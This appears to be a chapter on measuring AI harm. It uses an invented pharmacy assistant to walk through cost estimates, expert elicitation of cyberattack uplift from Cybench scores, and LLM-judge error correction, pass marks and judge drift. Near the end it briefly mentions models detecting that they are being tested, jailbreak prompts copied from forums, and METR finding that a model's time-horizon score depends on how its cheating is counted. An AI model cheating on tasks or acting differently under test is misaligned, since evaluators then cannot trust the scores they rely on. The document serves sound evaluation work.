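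Yu and colleagues round each factor to a power of ten or the nearest half-power, and arrive at $10,000. The rounding has little effect here because the errors nearly cancel: the failure rate rises from 0.6 to 1 per cent and the chance of a claim falls from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. With other inputs it could matter a great deal. If the failure rate were half as high, at 0.3 per cent, it would round down to 0.1 per cent and the estimated cost would fall tenfold. It is safer to multiply the unrounded figures and round the answer.

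The proxies are a bigger problem. The share of attacks includes jailbreaks on every subject. The chance of a claim is the number of lawsuits divided by the number of takedown notices, most of which demand that a website remove copied material. Rights holders can find a copied film on a website but will rarely see what a chatbot wrote in a private conversation, so the true chance of a claim per violation is probably much lower than 0.2 per cent. A lawsuit also may not end in an award.

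The award has a different fault, which pushes the estimate down. Awards vary so widely that Yu and colleagues averaged their logarithms and converted the result back into dollars. This gives a typical award, close to the median, but the expected cost depends on the ordinary mean, which a few huge awards can raise far above the typical one. Yu and colleagues put the award two standard deviations below the centre at $345 and the one two above it at $2.9 million. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, their standard deviation σ is about 2.26 (in natural logarithms), and

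mean award = typical award × e^(σ²/2) ≈ $31,591 × 13 ≈ $400,000

The expected cost then rises from $14,000 to about $175,000 a year. The bell curve may exaggerate the largest awards, so the plain average of the 202 awards would be a better figure. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that severe awards would add orders of magnitude to the cost, and they present the calculation as an illustration. A company that budgeted for claims using the typical award would still set aside far too little.

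### From a hacking test to a cyberattack

The pharmacy could eventually count injuries, but a developer whose model scores well on a hacking test has much less to count, because the harm depends on criminals who may not have used the model yet. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, therefore asked experts in a pilot study to convert test results into probabilities (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*).

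Their scenario is an attack by a cybercrime group on a large American company. It has six steps:

1. the number of groups that would attempt such an attack
2. the number of attempts each group makes in a year
3. the chance that targeted phishing emails get the group into the company's systems
4. the chance that, once inside, it develops and deploys malware successfully
5. the chance that it then reaches its goal, such as stealing data or collecting a ransom
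6. the financial damage of a successful attack

The study covered only the malware step. Professional forecasters in another project had put the chance of success at that step at 25 per cent for a group without a language model. The study's experts had to estimate how much a model would raise that chance.

The test was Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles from hacking competitions. Cybench measures each puzzle's difficulty by its *first-solve time*, the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five puzzles and asked, for each one, how likely the group would be to succeed in creating malware with the model if that puzzle were the hardest the model could solve.

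The experts followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). For each puzzle, they had seven and a half minutes to read a description and make a private estimate, five minutes to discuss everyone's estimates, and two and a half minutes to revise their own. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to produce a consensus. The researchers then averaged the revised estimates.

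The researchers invited 20 experts, and seven answered every question. Two of the seven had misread the question, so the researchers excluded their answers. The experts worked in two separate groups, and the table averages the final estimates of the five people whose published answers cover all five puzzles, three from Group A and two from Group B.

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | First-solve time | Group A | Group B | All five |
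|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues summarise the results as a 30 to 35 per cent chance of success with the models of the time, and 40 to 65 per cent with a model that can solve practically all of the benchmark.

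The groups disagreed about what the puzzles show. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development involves many connected problems that isolated puzzles leave out, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. More puzzles would not settle the disagreement. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues recommend measuring the steps more directly, for example by comparing how people perform with and without a model.

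The discussions also made the five answers less informative, closer to two opinions than five. On the hardest puzzle, everyone in Group A ended between 70 and 75 per cent, and both members of Group B chose 38. One of them wrote that the discussion had persuaded him or her to think more about how realistic the puzzle was. Some participants also felt pressure to raise their estimate with each puzzle, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

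If nothing else in the scenario changed, a rise from 25 to 58 per cent would multiply the expected damage by 2.3. Group A's figure would multiply it by 2.9 and Group B's by 1.5. A model good enough to solve Frog WAF would probably also write better phishing emails and attract more attackers, and the multipliers don't include those effects.

Cybench scores have risen quickly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports 12.5 per cent for GPT-4o in May 2024, about 20 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 60 per cent for Claude 4.5. Testers may have used different set-ups, so the comparison is rough. Newer models are stronger still, so the relevant estimates are those for a saturated benchmark. Once models solve nearly every task in Cybench, a conversion based on it cannot give higher estimates for more capable models.

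*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports estimates from a larger panel of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A larger panel depends less on one persuasive member, but a few years of experience cannot show whether a yearly risk estimate of 0.3 per cent is accurate.

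The pharmacy could run its own small IDEA session with pharmacists and toxicologists. Suppose five of them put the chance of injury at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 500, 1 in 200, 1 in 100 and 1 in 50. The median is 1 in 200, which gives 2.2 injuries a month. The mean is about 1 in 130, which gives 3.4. If the pharmacy has no reason to trust one expert more than another, it should use the mean, because expected harm is proportional to the chance of injury. The same issue arises with the copyright awards.

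### Language models as simulated experts

SaferAI expanded the pilot into a full method in December 2025. Analysts choose scenarios, break them into factors and estimate each factor assuming attackers get no help from AI. They then pick indicators such as benchmark scores, estimate how each factor changes as the scores rise, and combine the estimates in a simulation. The method also defines some terms the pilot left vague. For example, a model "can solve" a puzzle if it succeeds more than nine times in ten, and it usually fails on anything harder.

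The estimates for a world without AI come from historical rates, past cases and incident reports, and an outside expert reviews the estimates. To test whether such a review catches errors, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three errors, and he might have missed subtler ones.

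A single scenario can take a panel of human experts up to a month of part-time work, so SaferAI also tried using language models as simulated experts. The model receives a profile, such as an experienced tester who attacks companies' systems with their permission. It analyses what a system that could solve the puzzle would be capable of, makes an estimate, and checks that estimate for over- and underconfidence. The method averages the estimates from five profiles.

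In checks by Murray and colleagues, the simulated experts could tell harder puzzles from easier ones and predicted that models that solve harder puzzles would help attackers more. Their estimates also moved in the right direction when the researchers changed the attacker's skill or the company's defences. When given the same models' scores on two similar benchmarks, the simulated experts produced estimates that differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. These results show that the estimates are coherent, but coherent estimates can still all be wrong by the same amount. The simulated experts agreed closely with only one of the two groups of human experts they were compared with.

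The companion report by Murray, Quarks and colleagues describes a larger comparison, in which nine security experts estimated the factors of one ransomware scenario in two rounds. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities, but often lower estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage. Their estimates of total risk were lower and less uncertain than the humans' estimates, and both gaps grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. A developer that replaced its human panel with a simulated one could therefore get lower and less uncertain risk estimates, especially for more capable models, where risk should concern it most.

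The report finds more risk with current AI than without it in seven of its nine attack scenarios, but advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models also treat most factors as independent, although a better chance of success should attract more attackers. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one of the modellers explains that they could represent such links, but each would require another estimate from the experts.

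*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. The researchers hid one AI agent's score on a security benchmark and had the panel predict it from the other agents' scores. Panels simulated with GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on three benchmarks, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average score. When the researchers concealed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the panels' predictions on Cybench no longer tracked the real scores at all, so the panels had been relying on prior knowledge of the agents.

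The panels' stated uncertainty was less reliable. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Predicting an agent's score from the scores of similar agents is also much easier than predicting the damage from a kind of attack that has not happened. Lorenz and Fritz repeated three earlier studies with human experts, including the Cybench pilot, and found agreement on most quantities. The largest differences were on long-range forecasts and open-ended counts. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's companion report, so the test is not fully independent.

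For the pharmacy, a simulated panel might be a cheap way to find ambiguous questions before the real experts meet, but it would be a poor substitute for the log of 2,000 telephone mistakes.

### Grading how bad a failure is

So far the pharmacy has treated every wrong dose as equally likely to injure someone. The pharmacists could instead grade each failure from 1 (trivial) to 5 (life-threatening), but averaging the grades can mislead because the steps between them are not equal amounts of harm. Suppose one version of the assistant produces 100 failures, all of grade 3, and another produces 80 of grade 2 and 20 of grade 5. The averages are 3 and 2.6, so the second version looks safer even though it gives 20 life-threatening answers.

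*Anchoring* a scale means tying its levels to amounts of harm. In their test of chatbots on teenagers' mental-health problems, Yu and colleagues anchored a 0-to-3 clinical scale by using expert judgement to give its levels weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Two scenarios at level 2 add up to more than one at level 3 on the original numbers (4 against 3), but to less with the weights (0.8 against 1).

A deployer that wants to do the same has to describe each level by an observable outcome, such as "needs no treatment", "goes to hospital" or "suffers permanent damage". It then has to decide how many cases at one level are as bad as one case at the next, and record who decided and on what evidence. It can start from established medical scales, such as the Abbreviated Injury Scale for trauma. Because reasonable people will choose different weights, the deployer should also check whether its conclusion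 still holds when the weights change.

Some scales can be mistaken for measures of severity. The AIR 2024 benchmark, for example, measures how clearly a model refused, scoring a refusal as 1, an ambiguous reply as 0.5 and harmful compliance as 0. An ambiguous reply about a lethal dose could do more harm than full compliance with a minor request, even though it scores better.

The pharmacy measures its tolerance in injuries, so it has the simpler option of estimating a separate chance of injury for each kind of wrong dose. Suppose that 430 of the 450 monthly failures are slightly above the leaflet maximum and injure 1 customer in 1,000, while the other 20 are several times the maximum and injure 1 in 11. The total is still about 2.2 injuries a month, but the 20 large overdoses cause four-fifths of them. Eliminating 200 of the small overdoses would cut the failure rate from 4.5 to 2.5 per cent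 but still leave about two injuries a month. Eliminating the 20 large ones would cut the failure rate only to 4.3 per cent, but expected harm would fall to about 0.4 injuries a month, well within the tolerance.

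## Setting a pass mark and deciding

To set a pass mark, the pharmacy chain runs its calculation backwards. One injury a month allows a failure rate of 2 per cent, if 1 wrong answer in 200 injures someone. The judge catches 70 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 3 per cent of acceptable answers, so at that limit it would flag

0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.3%

The judge would still flag 3.0 per cent of a flawless assistant's answers, so the flag rates of a flawless assistant and a barely tolerable one differ by only 1.3 percentage points. If the managers confused the two kinds of rate and set the pass mark at 2 per cent, they would reject even a flawless assistant more than 99 times in 100.

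A pass mark of 4.3 per cent would be too lenient, because an assistant exactly at the limit would score below it about half the time by chance. The mark has to be lower, by an amount that depends on how much data the chain has.

### A test that allows for the judge's errors

*Noisy but Valid* treats the decision as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at or above the limit, and the alternative is that it is below. The deployer releases the system only if the data reject the null hypothesis, so the burden of proof is on the system. Write L for the limit and p₀ for the flagged rate expected at the limit. The other symbols are those of the earlier correction: n answers that the judge labelled, and m₁ failing and m₀ acceptable answers in the calibration set. Then

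pass mark = p₀ − 1.645 × √[ p₀(1 − p₀)/n + L² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − L)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ]

The factor 1.645 keeps the chance of passing a system at the limit to about 5 per cent. The three terms under the root are the uncertainties in the flagged rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. With 2,000 judged answers, 100 failing labels and 1,000 acceptable ones, the pharmacy's pass mark is 4.3 − 1.2, or about 3.2 per cent, and a flawless assistant would pass only about 60 per cent of the time. With the chain's original 200 acceptable labels, the mark would be 2.3 per cent, and a flawless assistant would pass about 27 per cent of the time.

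The paper proves that the chance of passing an over-limit system is at most the chosen 5 per cent plus terms that shrink as the samples grow. It also warns that its approximation may be imprecise when failures are rare, as they are at the pharmacy. A deployer can check the approximation by simulating the test a few thousand times with its own numbers.

The paper's simulations used a limit of 25 per cent, 100 hand labels and 10,000 judge labels. The researchers also tested small toxic-comment classifiers and the safety of Alpaca-7B's answers. False passes stayed at about 5 per cent or below throughout. With a good judge, the test wrongly rejected far fewer safe systems than a test on the hand labels alone. That advantage disappeared when the judge flagged half of all acceptable answers. Prediction-powered inference usually did better than the new test.

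The paper also derives the condition under which the judge-based test does better than hand-labelling a random sample. As with the Rogan-Gladen correction, the pharmacy chain's judge doesn't meet the condition because failures are too rare, so the chain would do better to hand-label a random sample.

One of the paper's examples shows how a small calibration set can cause a bad system to pass. A hate-speech classifier was wrong 41 per cent of the time, and the limit was 30 per cent. Among 25 hand-labelled tweets, the judge had wrongly objected to 9 of the 17 that the classifier got right. This made the judge look very prone to false alarms, so the test discounted most of its objections and passed the classifier.

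### Checking answers by hand

If pharmacists check a random sample and find no failures, they can bound the failure rate without a judge. *RubricWorld* (2026), a paper on improving the instructions of AI graders, gives the exact sample size needed:

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − L)

For a limit of 2 per cent, this is 149 answers, or about two and a half hours' work. The table shows the approximate chance that an assistant passes under this rule, under the judge-based test and under a larger hand check.

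| True failure rate | Judge on 2,000 answers, 1,100 calibration labels | 149 random hand checks, no failures allowed | 1,100 random hand checks, up to 14 failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 41% | 47% | over 99% |
| 1% | 24% | 22% | 85% |
| 2% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The 149 hand checks do about as well as the judge-based test with a small fraction of the labelling. But a single failure ends the test, so an assistant that fails only 1 per cent of the time would usually be rejected. If the pharmacists want to allow one failure, they need to check 236 answers.

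Both methods assume that the answers are independent, that they come from the conditions that matter to the chain, and that the hand labels are right. If the pharmacists overlook one failure in five, 149 apparently clean answers show only that the rate is below about 2.5 per cent. The judge-based test also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates as on the calibration set, so it can become unreliable even if the judge improves. If the judge's specificity on a new version rose from 0.97 to 0.98 and the chain kept its mark of 3.2 per cent, an assistant at the limit would pass about a third of the time.

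A clean result on a small sample proves little. The ready-made medical test described earlier had 60 dose prompts, and 60 clean answers would show only that the failure rate is below about 4.9 per cent. *RubricWorld* labels a requirement "unsupported" when even a perfect result could not meet it. A deployer can work this out before anyone runs the test.

Clean results are even less informative about rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. If none of them produces a harmful answer, the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 fall only slightly, to 0.77 times their previous value. A more probing test can provide much stronger evidence. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe systems but only 10 per cent of safe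 ones. One failed campaign is then as strong a sign of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts when comparing those two harm rates. A campaign that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

### Choosing how strict to be

The 5 per cent in these tests is a convention. If the chain accepted a 20 per cent chance of passing an assistant at the limit, its judge-based mark would rise to 3.7 per cent and a flawless assistant would pass 87 per cent of the time. Whether the chain should accept that chance depends on the harm each mistake does. Wrongly releasing the assistant injures customers, while wrongly blocking it lengthens telephone queues, and customers who need advice at night may guess. A chain that is replacing a dangerous service has more reason to accept the looser standard than one that is adding a convenience.

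The 5 per cent is the chance that an assistant exactly at the limit passes, but managers can easily misread it as the chance that an assistant which passed is over the limit. Suppose engineers test 100 versions, of which 90 are exactly at the limit and 10 are flawless. About four or five of the 90 pass, and about six of the 10 flawless ones. More than 40 per cent of the versions that pass are then at the limit. If most of a team's early versions have been bad, the team needs stronger evidence than the usual 5 per cent test gives.

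The chain also needs a safety margin for conditions it hasn't tested. In the earlier example, questions about combined medicines doubled in the cold season, which raised the failure rate by a third. An assistant tested in summer would therefore need a failure rate below 1.5 per cent to stay below 2 per cent in winter. This lowers the judge-based pass mark to 2.9 per cent, at which a flawless assistant would fail the test more often than it passed. With hand checks, the same margin only raises the number of clean answers needed from 149 to 199.

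The margin should also cover the uncertain chance of injury, which no amount of precision in the test can correct for.

### Separate marks for separate harms

Averaging results into one composite score, which a vendor or manager may prefer, lets a good result on one harm offset a bad result on another. Suppose the chain tolerates failures on 2 per cent of dose questions and 3 per cent of interaction questions, and combines the two rates with equal weights. These figures are invented and are true rates, so there is no sampling error.

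| | Limit | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses | 2% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| Missed interactions | 3% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Composite | 2.5% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Both versions pass on the composite, but version B gives twice as many wrong doses as the chain tolerates and would injure about two customers a month. Changing the weights would only let a different breach pass. If doses had three-quarters of the weight, the composite limit would be 2.25 per cent, and an assistant that never gave a wrong dose could miss 9 per cent of interactions and still pass.

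*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, avoids this by giving safety a separate verdict, so a high acceptance rate cannot make up for wrongly accepted cases. It also gives each of its structural hypotheses a separate result of pass, fail or "not estimable".

Separate marks make it harder for a good system to pass. If a good assistant has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of five marks, and the results are independent, it meets all five only about a third of the time. The chain should allow for this by collecting more data, not by loosening the marks. It does not have to make each mark stricter because there are five of them, since an assistant that breaches any one limit has at most about a 5 per cent chance of meeting that mark, and so at most that chance of passing overall.

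A composite is reasonable when the chain's tolerance covers the total of harms that share a unit, such as injuries from doses and interactions.

### Fixing the rule in advance

Before anyone sees a score, the chain should write down the pass mark, the sample size, the judge and its instructions, and how many attempts it allows. It should cap attempts because if engineers try ten versions that are all exactly at the limit, with fresh answers and labels each time, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. *Noisy but Valid* adds that testers should not choose the judge on the same labels they use to measure its errors.

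*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) describes a test of a small local model with a decision rule that the researchers sealed beforehand. The rule uses both an upper and a lower bound on the error rate and allows three outcomes, so that a small sample does not automatically count as a success or a failure. For the pharmacy, a similar rule would be:

- below 3.2 per cent flagged: the assistant passes
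- above 5.5 per cent: it fails, because its failure rate is very probably above the limit
- in between: the evidence is inconclusive

The current assistant's flagged rate is 6 per cent, so it fails.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

A judge need not decide every case. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, describe a method from August 2026 that limits the share of errors among the cases a judge does decide. It works as follows:

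1. The judge labels a calibration set whose correct labels are known. The method calculates how uncertain each verdict is from the probabilities the judge gives to "true" and "false".
2. For each possible cut-off, it counts the verdicts that are certain enough and the errors among them, then calculates an upper bound on the error rate. For example, 6 errors in 300 verdicts give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3.9 per cent.
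3. It chooses the cut-off that lets the judge decide the most cases while keeping that bound below the target.
4. When the judge is too uncertain about a new case, the method searches the web and has the judge try again, with a second cut-off. If the judge is still too uncertain, the case goes to a person.

Badshah and colleagues tested four judges on answers from two models to four sets of factual questions. The average error rate stayed at or below the target in every combination. But a strict target of 5 per cent left most of the cases to people, as no judge decided more than 21 per cent of them and several decided almost none. Web search helped a lot at looser targets. At a target of 20 per cent, it increased the share of cases that one judge decided on one question set from 7 to 82 per cent.

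The tests didn't cover safety judgements, and no people reviewed the cases that the judges declined. The correct labels came mostly from another language model that compared answers with a reference. The proof applies only to a pair of cut-offs fixed in advance, but the main method searches through many pairs. The researchers provide a more cautious version that corrects for this search.

The bigger problem for a deployer with rare failures is that the method sets a single limit for all errors. If 4.5 per cent of the pharmacy's answers are failures, a judge that confidently passes every answer meets a 5 per cent error target without catching any failures. The chain should instead limit the share of failures among the answers the judge passes. It could also replace the web search with a search of the package leaflets.

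Routing can also serve as a safeguard in the live product. Suppose the judge flags 1,500 of the 10,000 dose answers each month as uncertain, and pharmacists check these before customers see them. At a minute each, this takes 25 hours. If the 1,500 include 300 of the 450 failures and the pharmacists catch them all, 150 wrong answers still reach customers, or 1.5 per cent of the 10,000. The chain would have to confirm this by checking a random sample of the answers that reached customers without review.

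### When the evidence is inconclusive

Suppose the engineers improve the assistant and its flagged rate falls to 3.8 per cent, which is between the two marks. The corrected failure rate is about 1.2 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to about 3.2 per cent. The chain could collect more labels, narrow the assistant's use, add safeguards or release it in stages.

If the assistant is probably good enough, the obvious choice is to collect more hand labels. Checking a random sample of 1,100 answers by hand takes about 18 hours, and an assistant with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would pass that check 85 per cent of the time. Another thousand judge labels would help much less.

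The chain could send questions about combined medicines to a pharmacist, since the original assistant failed on 18 per cent of them and only 3 per cent of the rest. Each month the assistant would then answer 9,000 dose questions and cause about 1.35 injuries, down from 2.2 but still too many. The chain would also have to count any harm to customers who give up waiting for the pharmacist.

Adding safeguards can change the pass mark as well as the score. In the earlier example, blocking the 20 largest overdoses each month cut expected injuries to about 0.4 but barely changed the failure rate. The assistant would still fail the old 2 per cent limit, so the chain should recalculate that limit using the lower chance of injury and set a separate pass mark for large overdoses.

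A safeguard that rules out failures in some answers also reduces the testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) shows this for software in which a proof covers all but a small region of inputs. Suppose a simple program could guarantee the dose in the 90 per cent of the pharmacy's answers that quote the leaflet exactly. The overall failure rate would then be below 2 per cent if fewer than 20 per cent of the remaining answers were wrong. Showing this would take 14 clean answers from that remainder instead of 149, provided that the program made no mistakes.

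Engineers need to retest after adding a safeguard, because a change that looks sensible can make the system worse. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general rules to the instructions of a small model that answered from documents, and the number of test cases it passed fell from 26 to 9 out of 30. As a starting point, Commey suggests at least 100 test examples for an early application and more for riskier ones. For the pharmacy, 100 would be too few, because even a run with no failures would only put the failure rate below 3 per cent.

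In a staged release, the chain might offer the assistant to a tenth of its customers. Even at a failure rate of 4.5 per cent, 1,000 dose conversations a month would lead to about 0.2 injuries. Pharmacists could check every answer in about 17 hours and measure the failure rate on real questions. But each customer who uses the assistant still faces the full risk, so a staged release is a poor choice for a system that has clearly failed. The chain should also set the decision date in advance. If it checks the results every week and expands the release after the first good result, it will release bad assistants more often than the 5 per cent its standard allows.

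### What official instruments require

Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider. Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the effect on people's rights before they first use the system. That assessment covers how often they will use it, whom it could harm and how, and what they will do if it does. Whether these duties apply to a pharmacy's AI assistant depends on how the Act classifies it.

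In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends that organisations test a system in conditions similar to deployment, show that the remaining risk is within their tolerance, and decide explicitly whether to go ahead. Neither text sets a maximum failure rate or a sample size for deployers, so the pharmacy has to choose and defend its own.

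## Noticing when the score drifts from the harm

The pharmacy chain converted a flagged rate of 6 per cent into a failure rate of 4.5 per cent using its judge's specificity of 0.97 on the calibration set. The same flagged rate corresponds to a failure rate of 1.5 per cent if the specificity has since fallen to 0.95, or 7.2 per cent if it has risen to 0.99.

The table shows the reverse case, in which the assistant keeps failing on 4.5 per cent of questions and only the judge changes. (The pharmacy's figures are still invented.)

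| Judge's actual specificity | Flagged rate | Failure rate calculated with the old specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7.9% | 7.4% |
| 0.97 | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.99 | 4.1% | 1.6% |

Improving the judge is the more dangerous change for this chain. The new judge raises fewer false alarms, but the chain still subtracts the old number, so the assistant wrongly appears to be within its 2 per cent tolerance. A judge with no false alarms would flag 3.15 per cent of this assistant's answers, just below the pass mark of 3.2 per cent.

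The score can drift from the harm when the judge, the assistant, its users or the definition of harm changes. It can also drift when engineers tune the assistant to the score, or when the assistant detects that it is being tested.

### Updates to the judge

If a deployer uses another company's model as its judge, that company may replace the model without telling the deployer. The deployer's own engineers also change the judge whenever they reword the grading instructions. Either change can raise or lower the score even if the assistant stays the same.

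*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models as essay graders. Strictness changed in all five pairs, with the newer model stricter in some and more lenient in others. A measure of agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell with 4.6.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Scores vary somewhat even when the same version scores the proposals twice, so the last column shows how much of the turnover exceeds that variation.

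| Update | Average change, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% replaced | Excess over repeat scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (possibly chance) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Gemma's average score changed only slightly because the new version was stricter about weak proposals and more lenient about strong ones, and these larger changes mostly cancelled out. The new Mistral gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each.

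Zhang and Yang recommend a different remedy for each problem. If only the overall level of the scores has moved, the user can recalibrate. If the order has changed, the user has to rescore the old material with the new judge or keep the old judge, since no conversion formula can restore the order. If the judge no longer distinguishes between items, the user should stop using it for that task.

A judge that only passes or fails answers can go wrong in the same ways. The pharmacy would probably notice if a new judge flagged nearly everything or nearly nothing. It could easily overlook the change if the new judge still flagged 6 per cent of answers but now caught doses that are too close together and missed some single doses that are far too large.

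Rewording the judge's instructions can matter as much as replacing the judge model. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 sets of instructions based on the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each set to grade six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses graded as harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent. Most of that range remained among instructions that shared a structure and approach and differed only in phrasing.

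The effect was uneven. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points, though even that is more than the pharmacy's whole tolerance. Rates for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which wording was most accurate.

Detailed grading criteria may make a judge easier to replace. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark on how AI systems that control physical devices understand and respond to risks, gives its judge a reference answer and fixed criteria for each part of a response. Replacing GPT-5 as the judge with Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash changed the accuracy figures of five models by at most 1.5 points each. Changes of that size are small enough for ranking models whose scores range from 13 to 62 per cent, but would be too large for the pharmacy, where the expected flagged rates of a flawless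 assistant and a barely tolerable one differ by only 1.3 points.

### What retraining did to Perspective scores

Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, which made sense because slurs and coded language change. But it did not give users version numbers or announce every update.

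In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored a widely used set of about 100,000 prompts in February 2023. Other researchers had scored the prompts before September 2020. The number rated toxic fell 46 per cent, from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was identical.

They also rescored the responses of 37 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, which was then only about six months old. The main toxicity figure changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

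These changes can make a useless safety measure look effective. A 2022 paper on UDDIA, a detoxification method, compared new scores for UDDIA with older published scores for competing methods. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's outputs months after the paper appeared, and the average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent. Once all the methods had scores from the same date, UDDIA did worse against its competitors than the paper had reported.

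A deployer can avoid this mistake by saving every response it tests and rescoring the old responses whenever it compares them with new ones. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that a leaderboard also rescore a fixed control set each time it adds a model. If the control set's scores have changed, the leaderboard should rescore everything.

Perspective's last day of service is 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw is offering no direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Deployers that rely on Perspective should run it and their new judge on the same responses while both are available, because they won't be able to rescore anything with Perspective afterward. For later comparisons, they can also use the Perspective scores that Hartmann and colleagues published for 5.9 million pieces of text. A new judge that agrees closely with Perspective's scores may share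 its faults, so deployers still need to check it against human labels.

### Updates to the assistant

An update to the assistant can change both how often it fails and how well the judge detects its failures. In the earlier shared-calibration example, a safer assistant looked more dangerous because the judge mistook some of its warnings for failures.

The error can also make an assistant look safer than it is. Suppose a new version writes out a full day's schedule of tablets instead of a single dose. The judge has trouble adding up the tablets, so its sensitivity drops from 0.70 to 0.40. If the assistant still fails on 4.5 per cent of questions, the judge flags about 4.7 per cent of its answers, and the old correction converts that to an estimated failure rate of 2.5 per cent. The remedy is to label some of the new version's answers by hand.

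The deployer may not know that anything has changed, because suppliers sometimes update their models without giving them a new version name. Commey recommends keeping a fixed set of 50 to 200 test cases and running it after every change. He also suggests running the same automatic checks on live traffic and investigating when the results diverge from those on the test cases. A set of 200 will reveal a serious breakdown but is too small to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent, which would mean about four failures instead of two.

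### Changes in users, attackers and the definition of harm

A fixed test set gives the same score however much the users change. The pharmacy's customers might start asking about a newly approved weight-loss drug that none of the test questions mention, or copy a prompt from a forum that gets past the assistant's safeguards. Harm would increase while the score stayed the same. Harm can also fall without affecting the score, for instance when the cold season ends and fewer people combine medicines. To notice such changes, the chain has to sample current conversations, update its estimate of how often each type of question occurs, and write test questions for new types.

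The definition of a failure can change even if users and answers stay the same. If the manufacturer of a painkiller lowers the maximum dose on its leaflet, some answers that used to be acceptable become failures. A judge with the old leaflet in its instructions will still pass them, so the score will be too low until somebody updates the judge and relabels the affected answers. The chain should also recalculate the previous month's failure rate under the new definition. Otherwise the managers can't tell how much of a rise in the rate comes from the assistant and how much from the new leaflet.

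A scoring rule that nobody has thought much about can decide the result. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. METR didn't consider the figures robust, and someone who saw only one of them would have a very incomplete picture of the model. The rule would hardly matter for a model that rarely cheats, so it can become decisive when a newer model cheats more, even if nobody has changed the rule.

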